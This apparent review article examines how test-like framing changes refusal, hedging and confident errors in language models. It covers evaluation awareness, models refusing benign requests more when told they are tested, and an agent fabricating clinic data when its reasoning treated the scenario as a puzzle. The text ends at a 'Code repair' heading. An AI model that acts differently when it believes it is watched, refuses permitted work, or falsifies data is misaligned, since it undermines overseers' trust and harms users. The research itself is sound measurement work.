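# How Test Framing Changes Refusal and Hedging in Language Models, and What Hedging Says About Confident Errors

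## What counts as a refusal, a hedge, a confident error and a test framing?

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Post-training is the later stage of training that turns such a model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Developers and outside researchers compare the resulting assistants on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed scoring method. A benchmark score is a good guide to a model only if the model behaves much the same when it isn't being tested. Researchers have begun to check whether that holds for two behaviors: declining to answer, and marking an answer as uncertain. Their papers define these behaviors differently, and some of the differences are large enough to change the results.

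Suppose a model is asked "What is 17 × 24?", to which the answer is 408. The reply "I can't help with that request" is a refusal, in which the model declines to help, usually because it treats the request as disallowed or unsafe. A refusal would be odd for a multiplication but is normal for a request for bomb-making instructions. "I don't know" is an abstention, in which the model declines because it does not have the answer. "It's probably 418" is a hedged answer because it gives a number and marks it as uncertain, though the number is wrong. "418" on its own is a confident error because it is wrong and carries no warning. "Confident" describes only the wording, since a model can write "418" flatly while its internal probabilities favour that number only slightly.

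An answer can be both hedged and correct, as in "It's probably 408." Some studies also track answer-only compliance, the share of replies that contain only the answer. Taken literally, this standard leaves no room for a hedge, so a prompt that asks for only the number can lower the count of hedged replies without increasing the model's confidence in its arithmetic.

A model might also reply "Do you want the exact product or an estimate?" This is pointless for a clear sum, but asking for clarification may be the best reply when a question lacks a necessary detail. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) treats clarifying, abstaining and answering as three separate choices. According to the paper, a model should ask the user for clarification when a question has several plausible readings, and abstain when its possible answers contradict one another on the facts. In practice the two cases are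 hard to tell apart, because models sometimes attribute a gap in their knowledge to an ambiguity that isn't in the question.

Most studies have no separate category for clarification requests. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five models factual questions with and without a key detail, and their rubric counts a reply that only asks for the detail as an abstention. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, use AbstentionBench, a benchmark with many unanswerable questions, on which a request for clarification counts as correct. But elsewhere they count abstaining on an answerable question as an error, and in their mathematics tests they record a reply with no marked final answer as "I don't know" and score it as wrong.

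*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) labels replies by loosely matching their text to a reference answer, so a clarification request counts as a wrong answer. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, such requests made up 4.0% of the replies from one small model, 15.6% from another and 21.7% from a third. The rubric that Sadi and colleagues use would move more than a fifth of the third model's replies from "wrong" to "abstained". Under the paper's labels, a clarification request without a hedging phrase would also count as a confident error, even though it asserts nothing.

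### What makes a prompt look like a test

Evaluation framing is wording or layout that makes a prompt look like a test, however the model interprets it. Studies apply the idea to four different things.

The bluntest is a plain statement that this is a test. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, placed short notes in front of requests to four models, and one of the notes described the conversation as a formal AI safety evaluation, scored by a red-team review. (A red team is a group that attacks a system in order to find its faults.)

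A notice that somebody reviews the replies is a weaker test framing, and it need not mention a test. The same study has two notes about logging. In one, the logs are used for service quality and product improvement, and in the other, an AI safety team reviews them for compliance with usage policies. The second note does not contain the words "test", "evaluation" or "benchmark", so comparing the two separates the effect of a safety review from that of plain monitoring.

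A prompt can be laid out like an exam without any announcement that it is a test. It may have four lettered options, a header that resembles a marking scheme, or a request to write out the working step by step before the final answer (known as chain of thought). *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested how far layout alone can make a prompt pass for a test. Devbunova had another model rewrite prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, as benchmark items such as multiple-choice questions. She then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, trained to tell ordinary benchmark questions from ordinary chat. The probe classed 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as tests. When the rewriting only made the tone formal and academic, the figure stayed near zero.

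The remaining kind of test framing is a stated scoring rule, a line in the prompt that says how many points correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions earn. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is more than zero only when p is above one half. This cut-off is the correctness threshold. Unlike a bare statement that the prompt is a test, a scoring rule gives the model a definite reason to abstain on some questions.

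Experiments often combine several of these. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) compared test-like and production-like prompts on a single model, GPT-OSS-20B. In one comparison, the test-like prompt included a notice of review and asked the model to show its steps, while the other prompt asked for only the final answer, as briefly as possible. A difference between the two could come from the notice, the request for steps or the demand for brevity. The study also has prompts that praise caution and prompts that praise confidence. These encourage the model to be more cautious or more confident, but they assign no points and so set no threshold.

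Test framing is a feature of the prompt, while evaluation awareness is the model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition may show in the model's reasoning, its internal activity or its answers about its situation. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment (real use), and separates it from the propensity to consider the matter unprompted and then act on it.

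To measure the capability, they show a model a recorded conversation and ask it up to five closed questions about whether the conversation came from a test. The conversation's score is the share of answers that say "test". They then summarise the scores with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Twelve models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89 on 746 conversations. These results are well above chance, but they come from asking directly, and a model that can answer such a question may never raise it during ordinary work.

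Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* that shallow formatting cues can also shift behaviour even where the model has no reusable internal representation of being tested. This matters for reading older work. Ahmed and colleagues use "evaluation awareness" for shifts in length, caution and formatting that appear when models infer a test, but they vary the wording and observe the reply. Their results are evidence about framing, and finding out whether the model recognised a test would need a different kind of measurement.

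### How studies count

Every refusal or hedging rate depends on how researchers sort replies. For refusals, *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists phrase searches, classifiers trained to detect them, and general-purpose language models used as judges. The trained classifiers are convenient but may miss refusals phrased in the style of a particular application. Researchers usually check automatic methods against human coders, and some use only human coders.

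Word lists take the least work to apply and give the same result every time. Ahmed and colleagues mark a reply as a refusal if it contains phrases such as "cannot help", "disallowed", "unsafe" or "won't provide", and as hedged if it contains words such as "uncertain", "might", "unsure" or "probably". This method doesn't account for context, so a helpful code review that describes a function as unsafe would match the refusal list.

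Missed refusals are a bigger problem for phrase lists than false alarms. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares a list of 31 phrases with human judgement on 200 replies from 32 models. The list was right about 93.0% of the replies it flagged as refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly ones in indirect language. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) found that a search for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe missed 20 refusals written with a curly one. In another part of their data, 4 of the 67 replies that their filter flagged were real answers.

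Lists also differ in how they classify the same or similar words. Ahmed and colleagues count "uncertain" as a hedge, while Li, Zhou and colleagues count it as an abstention if it appears in the final answer box. Ahmed and colleagues also count "probably" as a hedge, but Sadi and colleagues put the near-synonym "likely" in a middle category, "qualified", together with plain statements. Hedging rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare directly, even when the models and questions are similar.

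A language model acting as judge reads the whole reply and can catch an indirect refusal. Nayan and colleagues found 21 significant framing effects out of 140 with a judge, but only one with keywords. However, a judge applies whatever definition its instructions contain. The judge used by Garg and colleagues counts a reply as a refusal if it gives no substantive help or offers a safe alternative, though other researchers might call the latter a partial answer. Judges can also be less accurate in some languages than in others. Native speakers who checked that judge's labels agreed with it closely in four Indian languages, with Cohen's kappa between 0.85 and 0.91 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement), but kappa was only 0.56 in Telugu. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements in Telugu, so the problem may be fixable.

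Human coders are the usual standard of comparison. They do well on clear cases but less well on partial refusals and hedges. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two coders sorted 500 samples into compliance, refusal and partial refusal, and agreed on 97% of the refusals but only 49% of the partial refusals. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, two raters first reached a kappa of only 0.498 on verbal uncertainty, and they agreed fully only after rereading the definitions and rescoring the answers. Raters can also agree because they share a misreading of the rubric, which an agreement statistic won't detect. The same two raters had both marked clarification requests as wrong answers, a mistake the researchers later corrected.

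### Why refusals and hedges need separate counts

Refusals and hedges should be counted separately, not combined into a single measure of caution. The best evidence for this comes from *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, in which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and coded how the models declined. Of the 3,200 prompts, 2,461 drew a written reply that did not comply. A model judge coded each of these replies for hedging and several other features, including apologies, empathy, moral criticism and offers of other help. The hedging rate was zero for all 16 models. Two human coders also found no hedges among the 77 refusals in a validation sample, though a second judge model marked one. About 90% of the refusals were explicit, such as "I can't help with that".

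This study uses "hedge" more narrowly than others do, to mean words that soften the refusal itself, as in "I don't think I can do this". The prompts were also all harmful. The count of zero hedges therefore shows that a search for hedges among refusals of this kind will find none, but not how often the same models would write "probably" before a date or a sum. If a study reports hedging as a share of all replies, a model that starts to refuse more will seem to hedge less, because refusals have replaced answers that might have contained a hedge.

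A smaller result from Kashif and colleagues also supports counting refusals and disclaimers separately. They asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. One model, Llama 3.1, refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. But when the three models did answer, they opened with a disclaimer about being an AI more often for Americans (28 of 160 replies) than for North Koreans (8 of 137). Adding refusals and disclaimers together would hide both patterns. Kashif and colleagues recommend a third category for replies that disclaim and then answer.

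These counts miss some refusals. In about 2% of cases in the 16-model study, the provider's safety filter blocked the request and the model wrote nothing. The judge model refused to classify another 0.5% of the replies. The missing cases are few, but they are unlikely to be random because they involve the most extreme requests or content the judge was trained to avoid.

### The confident-error rate

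Ahmed and colleagues mark each reply 0 or 1 for accuracy, refusal and hedging. A confident error, which they call "wrong but confident", is a reply marked 0 on all three. The scheme has no mark for abstention. "I don't know" is not among the sample phrases they give for the refusal and hedging word lists, so an abstention could be counted as a confident error unless the full lists include its wording. It is sensible to count abstentions as refusals when identifying confident errors.

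The share of replies that are confident errors splits into two factors. A confident error is a reply that is wrong and also neither hedged nor refused. The probability that two things are both true equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, so:

P(confident error) = P(wrong) × P(neither hedged nor refused, given wrong)

The first factor depends on how often the model fails to produce the right answer, and the second on how it words those failures. The confident-error rate can therefore fall because the model makes fewer mistakes, or because it makes just as many and flags more of them. These are different improvements for a user, and the rate alone doesn't show which one occurred.

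A hypothetical model receives 100 questions. It replies "I don't know" to 10, answers 60 correctly and gets 30 wrong. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers instead of abstaining, is 90%. Its selective risk, the share of attempted answers that are wrong, is 30 out of 90, or 33%. The two figures need to be read together because a model can reach a very low selective risk by abstaining on every difficult question.

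Now suppose the model hedges 30 of its 90 answers at random, covering a third of the right answers (20) and a third of the wrong ones (10). The other 20 wrong answers have no hedge, so the confident-error rate is 20%. Hedged and unhedged answers are wrong equally often (10 of 30 and 20 of 60, or 33%), so the hedges don't help a reader spot wrong answers.

Suppose instead that 24 of the 30 hedges are on wrong answers and 6 are on right ones. Only 6 confident errors remain. Hedged answers are now wrong 80% of the time, and unhedged answers 10% of the time. Coverage and selective risk are unchanged because the model gives the same answers as before.

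The table adds one case where the model hedges every answer and another where it makes half as many mistakes (75 right, 15 wrong) but still hedges at random. The last column uses hedging as a signal to tell wrong answers from right ones.

| Case | Coverage | Selective risk | Confident-error rate | Hedged answers that are wrong | AUROC of the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hedges at random | 90% | 33% | 20% | 33% | 0.50 |
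| 30 hedges, mostly on errors | 90% | 33% | 6% | 80% | 0.85 |
| A hedge on every answer | 90% | 33% | 0% | 33% | 0.50 |
| 30 hedges at random, half as many errors | 90% | 17% | 10% | 17% | 0.50 |

The model that hedges everything has the lowest confident-error rate of the four, although its hedges carry no information and it is wrong as often as before. A low rate is good news only with evidence that the model hedges a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Showing this requires comparing the share of hedged answers that are wrong with the share of unhedged answers that are wrong. In the bottom row both shares are 17%, so the hedges again carry no information, even though the confident-error rate is half that of the top row.

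The confident-error rate also depends on the denominator. The 20 confident errors in the top row are 20% of all replies, 22% of attempted answers and 67% of wrong answers, and a paper might reasonably report any of these. The counting method can change all three. If a word list misses the ten "I don't know" replies, each scores 0 for accuracy, refusal and hedging and so counts as a confident error, which raises the top row's rate from 20% to 30% of all replies.

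## Do models refuse more when they are told that they are being tested?

Researchers have mostly studied this question with harmful requests. Models refuse many of these but not all, so refusal can rise or fall. Safety benchmarks also consist largely of harmful requests, so a model that refuses more of them when the prompt mentions a test will look safer than it is in ordinary use. Several studies have found that models do refuse more when the prompt mentions a test. Others have found that models also refuse more when prompts look more like real use, and it isn't obvious that both findings can be right.

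### Five cues in six languages

Garg and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison. They took 199 harmful and 200 benign requests, each in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, and put a short text, which they call a cue, in front of every request. All five cues begin with "You are a helpful AI assistant." The baseline cue ends there, and the other four add a note about logging, review or testing.

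Four open models, meaning models whose developers publish their parameters, answered each request once under each cue, which gave 47,880 replies. The judge model received the request and the reply but not the cue, so the mention of a test could not directly influence its verdict. The table gives the change from the baseline cue in percentage points, averaged over the four models and six languages.

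| Note added to the baseline cue | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Replies are logged for service quality and product improvement | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Replies are logged and an AI safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| Machine-style tag for a red-team safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Explicit announcement of a scored safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |

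Explicitly telling the models that they were being tested raised refusal of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language, and the rise was significant in 23. Average refusal rose from about 75% to 89%, so the share of harmful requests not refused fell from about 25% to 11%. Running a benchmark with this announcement would reveal less than half as many failures as running it without.

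Models refused 4.6 points more often when the note about logging also mentioned an AI safety team, and refusal was higher in all 24 combinations. A note that mentioned only logging had little effect. The effect was not significant for two of the four models, and when a second judge relabelled a sample of 7,200 replies, it was 0.7 points, indistinguishable from zero.

The explicit announcement is harder to interpret because it includes more than the fact that the model is being tested. It adds that reviewers are checking whether the model complies with harmful requests, and that unsafe replies count as safety failures. A model could treat this as an instruction to refuse. The machine-style tag, which omits the sentence about failures, raised refusal by 9.0 points, compared with 13.8 for the announcement. That sentence might explain the difference, but so might the form of the tag, which stayed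 in English regardless of the request's language.

Refusal of benign requests rose by 3.9 percentage points, from about 6% to 10%, compared with 13.8 points for harmful requests. Because the baselines are so far apart, it is fairer to compare the odds of refusal, meaning the ratio of refusals to other replies. Depending on the model, the explicit announcement multiplied the odds of refusing a harmful request by between 2.35 and 3.45, and the odds of refusing a benign one by between 1.46 and 2.03. The effect is still larger for harmful requests, but the difference is smaller than the percentage points suggest. For Sarvam-M, an Indian model, the two ratios were close (2.35 and 2.03), and Garg and colleagues describe its response as generalized caution.

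Models refused benign requests more often when told that they were being tested, and the increase was larger in the five Indic languages than in English. In English, the refusal rate rose by only 1.1 percentage points, from about 13 replies in 800 to 22. In the Indic languages it rose by 4.5 points, from 6.9% to 11.3%, and Gemma-3-27B's rate in Kannada rose from 14.5% to 25.5%. Labelling errors may have inflated some of these rates. In Telugu, for instance, every label that the native speaker rejected was a "refusal" label on a reply that the speaker considered an answer. But such errors would probably inflate the baseline as well, so they don't easily explain the increase.

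For harmful requests, the rise in refusals was also larger in Indic languages (14.4 points) than in English (10.6 points). Without the announcement, the models refused slightly fewer harmful requests in Indic languages than in English (75% against 78%), but with it they refused about as many (89% against 88%). Announcing a safety test to the models would therefore hide a small weakness in Indic languages.

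### "A real situation" and "a grader will assess"

Nayan and colleagues tested many more models, with less uniform results. They took harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and gave 35 open models five versions of each. One version was the original, and the paper labels two others "academic standard" and "structured deception". In one of the remaining two, the model is told that the situation is real, and in the other, that a grader will assess its response.

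On the original prompts, the models complied 18.0% of the time on average. Compliance fell by 5.8 points when the prompt described the situation as real and by 4.8 points when it mentioned a grader. The other two versions barely changed the average.

Assuring models that the situation was real lowered compliance slightly more than the grader framing did. If models became careful only when they suspected a test, this assurance should have left compliance unchanged or raised it. The models that were best at telling test conversations from real ones were also the least affected by these framings (rank correlation −0.79), which would be surprising if recognising a test were the main reason for the change.

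The averages also hide a lot of variation. Each of the 35 models had four reworded versions to compare with the original, and only 21 of these 140 comparisons showed a significant effect. One model's compliance dropped by 44.3 points, while Qwen2-7B's rose by 30.1 points when the prompt described the situation as hypothetical. Some of the 35 were base models, which have had no post-training and often don't behave like assistants.

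A language model acting as judge found those 21 effects, while keyword matching found only one. The two methods agreed on the original prompts, where keyword matching measured 17.9% compliance. On the "real situation" version, keyword matching measured 17.3% and the judge 12.2%. The models probably avoided helping more often without using a stock refusal phrase, for example by giving vague or evasive replies, which keyword matching counts as compliance.

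A fall in compliance does not always mean a rise in refusals, because some replies neither comply nor refuse. The second experiment in the same study compared real and hypothetical versions of 2,587 tasks on a single small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% in the real version to 10.7% in the hypothetical one, but average compliance barely changed (11.2% and 11.4%). The share of replies that the researchers classed as ambiguous rose from 72.1% to 77.6%.

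The model's written reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness more than twice as often in the hypothetical version (3.9% against 1.7%), though it refused less there. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) gives similar individual examples. In some, a model carried out a harmful task after reasoning that the scenario was only hypothetical. In others, the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more aware of a test, and it complied where it had refused before. These examples show that awareness of a test can push a model towards compliance, but not how often this happens.

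### When more realistic prompts raise refusal

*StealthEval* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) most clearly challenges the idea that tests raise refusal. The researchers started with 371 role-playing prompts in which a character has a reason to lie. A language model rewrote each prompt five times to make it look more like real use, and the researchers kept the version that a probe rated most realistic. They then gave six models both the original and rewritten prompts. In the latest version of the paper, rewriting raised refusals by 12.82 percentage points and honest replies by 12.63 points, and lowered deceptive replies by 25.49 points.

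The result is less certain than the size of these figures suggests. An earlier version of the paper put the rise in refusals at 6.38 points, and the figures for individual models changed even more between versions. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 21.0 points more often after rewriting in the earlier version, but 2.43 points less often in the later one, which was not a significant change. The later version used a broader definition of refusal. The first judge counted only replies that refused on policy grounds, while the second also counted replies that deflected the question or discussed honesty. GPT-OSS-20B's refusals changed little after rewriting in either version, rising from 31 to 36 in the later one.

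Rewriting the prompts raised the share that passed the probe's threshold for real use from 14.8% to 26.4%, but most still fell below it.

A more basic problem is that rewriting the prompts changed the task. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline, fears the consequences and must answer the manager's question. A false excuse is a reasonable line for that character. In the rewritten prompt, a user says they missed the deadline and asks what to tell the manager. The model is now advising a person who may be about to lie to their employer, and in the published example Claude recommends honesty. A careful assistant might well play the liar in the first case and decline to help with the lie in the second, without considering whether either is a test. The study shows that role-play is a poor guide to how models give advice, but it is weak evidence that a realistic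 appearance alone makes them refuse.

### Safety tests, puzzles and simulations

A model's behaviour may also depend on the purpose it infers for a test. The Language Model Interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied this by having Gemini work as an agent, carrying out tasks over several steps with tools such as email or a command line. Each scenario offered an unethical way to reach the goal. In one, a clinic needs complete patient records for an audit, but some data are missing, and the agent can either invent the data or let the audit fail.

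A judge model read Gemini's reasoning and recorded what kind of situation it seemed to describe. When the reasoning described a trap or a safety evaluation, Gemini acted unethically less often than its average. When it described a puzzle, a capability challenge or a simulation without real consequences, Gemini acted unethically more often. In one run, the reasoning called the scenario a classic test of AI ethics, but Gemini manipulated the data anyway, apparently because of the puzzle's appeal, which the reasoning praised as "incredibly clever". Overall, Gemini's conduct was hardly better in runs where its reasoning clearly identified the scenario as artificial.

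If Gemini sometimes behaves worse because it takes a scenario for a game, its behavior in real use could be better or worse than in a safety test. The usual assumption is that it can only be worse. The team notes that its evidence is not causal. A model already inclined to take the shortcut may also be inclined to describe the scenario as a puzzle. The results also concern an agent's actions, which may not follow the same pattern as refusals in a chat.

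Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found that refusals also varied with the kind of test a model mentioned. They collected 500 replies from the reasoning model Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts that often led it to mention a test. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning mentioned no test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of capabilities, such as following instructions, and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of safety. These figures alone don't show that thinking about a safety test causes refusals, because the most harmful prompts may lead to more of both.

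To check this, they took a reply to each of 52 prompts, choosing replies whose reasoning had not mentioned a test. They replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a thought such as "Wait, the user might be testing me", and let the model continue from there 50 times. The model refused 58.7% of the time with that thought, 48.8% when the thought was about a test of following complex instructions, and 70.7% when it was about a test of the ability to refuse. The last thought is close to an instruction to refuse, so the 21.9-point gap between the last two rates is probably near the upper end of the effect such thoughts can have.

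All of the inserted thoughts, including those about capabilities, gave higher refusal rates than the 42.3% in the original replies. The comparison is rough because there was only one original reply per prompt. Still, the result differs from the pattern in Gemini, where reasoning about a capability challenge was associated with worse behaviour than usual. Seeing a task as a puzzle may affect an agent pursuing a goal more than a chatbot that only has to answer or decline.

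When a model writes on its own that it is being tested, that remark may not be the main reason it refuses more. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, suppressed the neurons associated with such remarks in another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, and found that the loss of the remarks explained only 4–10% of the resulting fall in refusal.

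### What each study compares with a test

Much of the apparent conflict arises because studies use the word "deployment" for different prompts. Garg and colleagues use it for a cue with no added note, while Nayan and colleagues use it for an explicit assurance that the situation is real, which people rarely give when they ask a chatbot for help. A study that compares a test notice with such an assurance, but has no plain version of the prompt, can't show whether one of them lowers refusal or both raise it by different amounts.

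*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) included all three conditions, introducing the same 20 items as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a user in a live interaction, or as a standalone request. The assistant model OLMo-3-Instruct refused 59.3% of the time in the evaluation condition, 55.0% with the live user and 47.5% with the standalone request. The 11.8-point difference between the evaluation and the standalone request is significant even with so few items, but the 4.3-point difference between the evaluation and the live user is not. Comparing only the evaluation and the live user would therefore have shown no clear effect on this model's refusal rate, although it complied with harmful requests less often in the evaluation (3.6%) than with the live user (7.1%).

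Three other models, Mistral-Small-3.2, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, refused 9 to 20 points more often with the live user than with the evaluation. The base version of OLMo-3 also refused more often with the live user, by 10.7 points, which suggests that post-training reversed the effect in that family. The main judge assessed whether the model had helped with the harmful task. Most of the differences between families disappeared when Burnat and Davidson used a second judge that looked for unsafe content in the reply. OLMo-3-Instruct still produced fewer harmful replies in the evaluation condition than with the live user. Burnat and Davidson present the work as a pilot, and 20 items are too few to rank models by how they respond to being tested.

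| Study | Wording for a test | Wording for real use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Scored safety evaluation | No added note | More refusal with the test |
| Nayan and colleagues | A grader will assess the response | This is a real situation | Less compliance with either than with the original prompt |
| Burnat and Davidson, OLMo-3-Instruct | Internal safety evaluation | User in a live interaction | More refusal with either than with a standalone request |
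| Xiong and colleagues | Original role-play | First-person request for advice | More refusal with real use |

The first three rows are compatible. Telling a model that it is in a safety test makes it more cautious than a plain prompt does, and telling it that the situation is real can do the same. The last row doesn't contradict the others, because it has no plain prompt for comparison and also changes the task.

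One explanation for these results is that a model becomes more careful at any sign of seriousness and less careful at any sign that nothing is at stake. Mentions of safety evaluations, real situations and live users would then all increase caution, while hypothetical cases, role-play and puzzles would reduce it. This fits most of the results and doesn't require the model to have any belief about whether it is being tested.

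But seriousness can't be the whole explanation. A note that replies are logged for product improvement also suggests that somebody will look at them, yet it had almost no effect until it mentioned an AI safety team. In the experiment by Zhuang and Aranguri, the thought of a capabilities test led to fewer refusals, though such a test is no less serious than a safety test. Mentioning safety seems to have a separate effect, perhaps because it reminds the model of rules it learned in post-training. But a reminder of the rules doesn't explain everything either, because the words "real situation" lowered compliance without mentioning safety.

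The seriousness explanation is also too easy to fit to the data afterwards. If a model refuses more with a live user than in an evaluation, one can say that the live user is more serious, and if it refuses less, one can say that the evaluation is. A fair test would compare a plain prompt with one that has a cue raising the stakes without mentioning safety or a test. None of these studies has such a cue. Separating a model's belief that it is being tested from the wording that conveys it also takes further experiments, including some that vary the format and the context independently.

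### Harmless requests

We can learn much less from these results about harmless tasks, which models rarely refuse even without a test notice. The best available figure is the rise of 1.1 points for benign requests in English. The largest effect that Garg and colleagues found for benign requests in any model was about a doubling of the odds of refusal. If a model refuses 1% of ordinary mathematics questions, doubling the odds would raise that rate to about 2%, a change that an experiment with a few dozen questions would usually miss.

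The study of 35 models can't narrow this down because Nayan and colleagues used identical text for their 120 harmless prompts in every condition. The measured difference between conditions on these prompts was close to zero (0.14 points on average), which shows that the measuring procedure adds little noise. It doesn't show whether models ignore a test notice when the request is harmless.

The notices are also the wrong kind for this purpose, because nearly all of them concern safety. A model told that reviewers are looking for unsafe replies has no obvious reason to treat an arithmetic question differently. An exam notice might have a different effect, since it suggests that the answer should be correct rather than safe. A refusal count would also miss the most likely change, which is in hedging. If a model answered every question in both conditions but added "probably" to its answers in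 only one, the count would show no effect of framing.

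## What changes in mathematics, code and citation tasks?

Very few researchers have tested whether a test-like prompt changes how often a model hedges, abstains or makes confident errors on harmless tasks. The most direct evidence comes from Ahmed and colleagues, who tested one model, GPT-OSS-20B, with only 19 to 50 replies in each condition. Far more research covers whether coding models admit failure, but nearly all of it keeps the framing fixed.

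### Five comparisons on one model

GPT-OSS-20B is an open model that OpenAI trained on text up to June 2024, according to OpenAI's *gpt oss*. It reasons in hidden text before it answers, and a setting controls how much it reasons. Ahmed and colleagues ran it on their own computer without search or other tools, so it had to recall or work out everything.

They wrote a test-like and a production-like prompt for each task and ran both at the Medium and High reasoning settings, giving four groups of replies, or cells, per scenario. The table omits one of the six scenarios, which praises caution or confidence and doesn't suggest a test.

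| Scenario | Test-like prompt | Production-like prompt | Replies per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Headers like a marking scheme, with steps | Casual wording, answer only | 50 |
| Review notice | "Your reasoning will be reviewed, show steps" | Only the final answer, as briefly as possible | 24 |
| Urdu headers | Marking-scheme headers in Urdu, with steps | Casual English, final number only | 24 |
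| Code repair | Exam-style wording, one marked block of code | Casual wording, the same block of code | 19 |
| Citations | Exactly three identifiers, no hedging | Up to three identifiers, or admit uncertainty | 20 |

Programs scored every reply, using word lists to identify refusals and hedges. For arithmetic tasks, a program compared the last whole number in the reply with the right answer, so it could mark a correct reply wrong if another number came after the answer. A reply normally had to be a single number to count as answer-only. For code tasks, the checks searched the text of each repair for expected patterns but did not run the code.

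The study sampled the model's replies partly at random (at a temperature of 1.0) but used a fixed seed, so the same prompt always produced the same reply. This makes the study easy to reproduce, but chance still affects the comparison. When two prompts differ, the same random numbers lead to different text, so a right answer to one version and a wrong answer to the other may be luck. Measuring that luck would require several seeds, and the study reports only one. Repeating a prompt with the same seed adds no information, so 50 replies count as 50 observations only if they come from 50 different problems.

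### Mathematics

The main mathematics scenario covers long multiplication, remainders, number base conversions, common divisors and multiples, and date calculations. Refusals were near zero in every condition. With the test-like prompt, accuracy was 0.02 higher at the Medium setting (one more correct reply out of 50) and 0.12 higher at High (six more). A difference of six could easily be chance unless the model was getting nearly everything right.

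The form of the replies changed much more. Answer-only compliance fell by 0.42 at Medium and 0.40 at High, about 20 replies in each case. The reasoning grew from an average of 886 to 1,249 characters at Medium and from 729 to 1,025 at High. Across tasks, the change in length correlated only weakly with the change in accuracy (about 0.07 at Medium and 0.27 at High).

The High setting should produce more reasoning than Medium, but here it produced less. Ahmed and colleagues define reasoning length as the length of the visible steps, but elsewhere they describe it as hidden reasoning. If the measure covers only visible steps, the model may have reasoned for longer at High and shown less of it.

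The published results include no hedging rate for the main mathematics scenario, so the evidence on hedging comes from the review notice and the Urdu headers, which have 24 replies per cell. A rate of 0.083 is only two replies, so the table below uses counts, with the test-like prompt first in each pair. The last column applies the study's definition of a confident error and assumes no refusals. Some entries are ranges because the published rates don't show whether a hedged answer was right or wrong.

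| Comparison | Right answers | Change in answer-only replies | Hedged replies | Implied confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review notice, Medium | 15 v. 16 | −1 | 0 v. 1 | 9 v. 7–8 |
| Review notice, High | 18 v. 16 | −6 | 2 v. 0 | 4–6 v. 8 |
| Urdu headers, Medium | 20 v. 18 | −1 | 2 v. 0 | 2–4 v. 6 |
| Urdu headers, High | 16 v. 19 | −4 | 2 v. 0 | 6–8 v. 5 |

Across the four comparisons, the test-like and production-like prompts each got 69 right answers out of 96, so any difference in confident errors must come from hedging. Six replies to test-like prompts hedged, compared with one reply to a production-like prompt. If each hedge were equally likely to come from either kind of prompt, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in eight. The direction fits Ahmed and colleagues' claim that test-like prompts increase hedging, but seven hedged replies are too few to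 establish it.

The published counts of confident errors for the review notice don't fit the accuracy figures. Ahmed and colleagues report two confident errors with the notice and four without it, at both the Medium and High settings. But at Medium, the model got nine answers wrong with the notice and hedged none of its replies. If only two of those nine were confident errors, the other seven must have been refusals, which is hard to believe because the model almost never refused arithmetic problems elsewhere. Judging by the accuracy figures, the model made slightly more confident errors with the notice than without it at Medium, and fewer at High.

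The model also didn't always do what the prompt asked. The review notice came with an instruction to show steps, yet at Medium, 22 of 24 replies contained only the answer. The test-like version of the main scenario reduced answer-only replies far more. In one place the paper says that scenario's prompt requested steps, and in another that it permitted brief ones.

The Urdu scenario changes even more at once. The test-like prompt has Urdu headers, a marking scheme and a request for steps in formal Urdu, while the other prompt is in casual English and asks for just a number. With the Urdu headers, two more replies were correct at Medium and three fewer at High. Ahmed and colleagues take the fall at High as a warning about performance in languages other than English, but three replies are weak evidence for that. Garg and colleagues instead wrote every cue in the language of the request and kept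 the request the same, so a comparison within one language changes only the cue.

### Code repair

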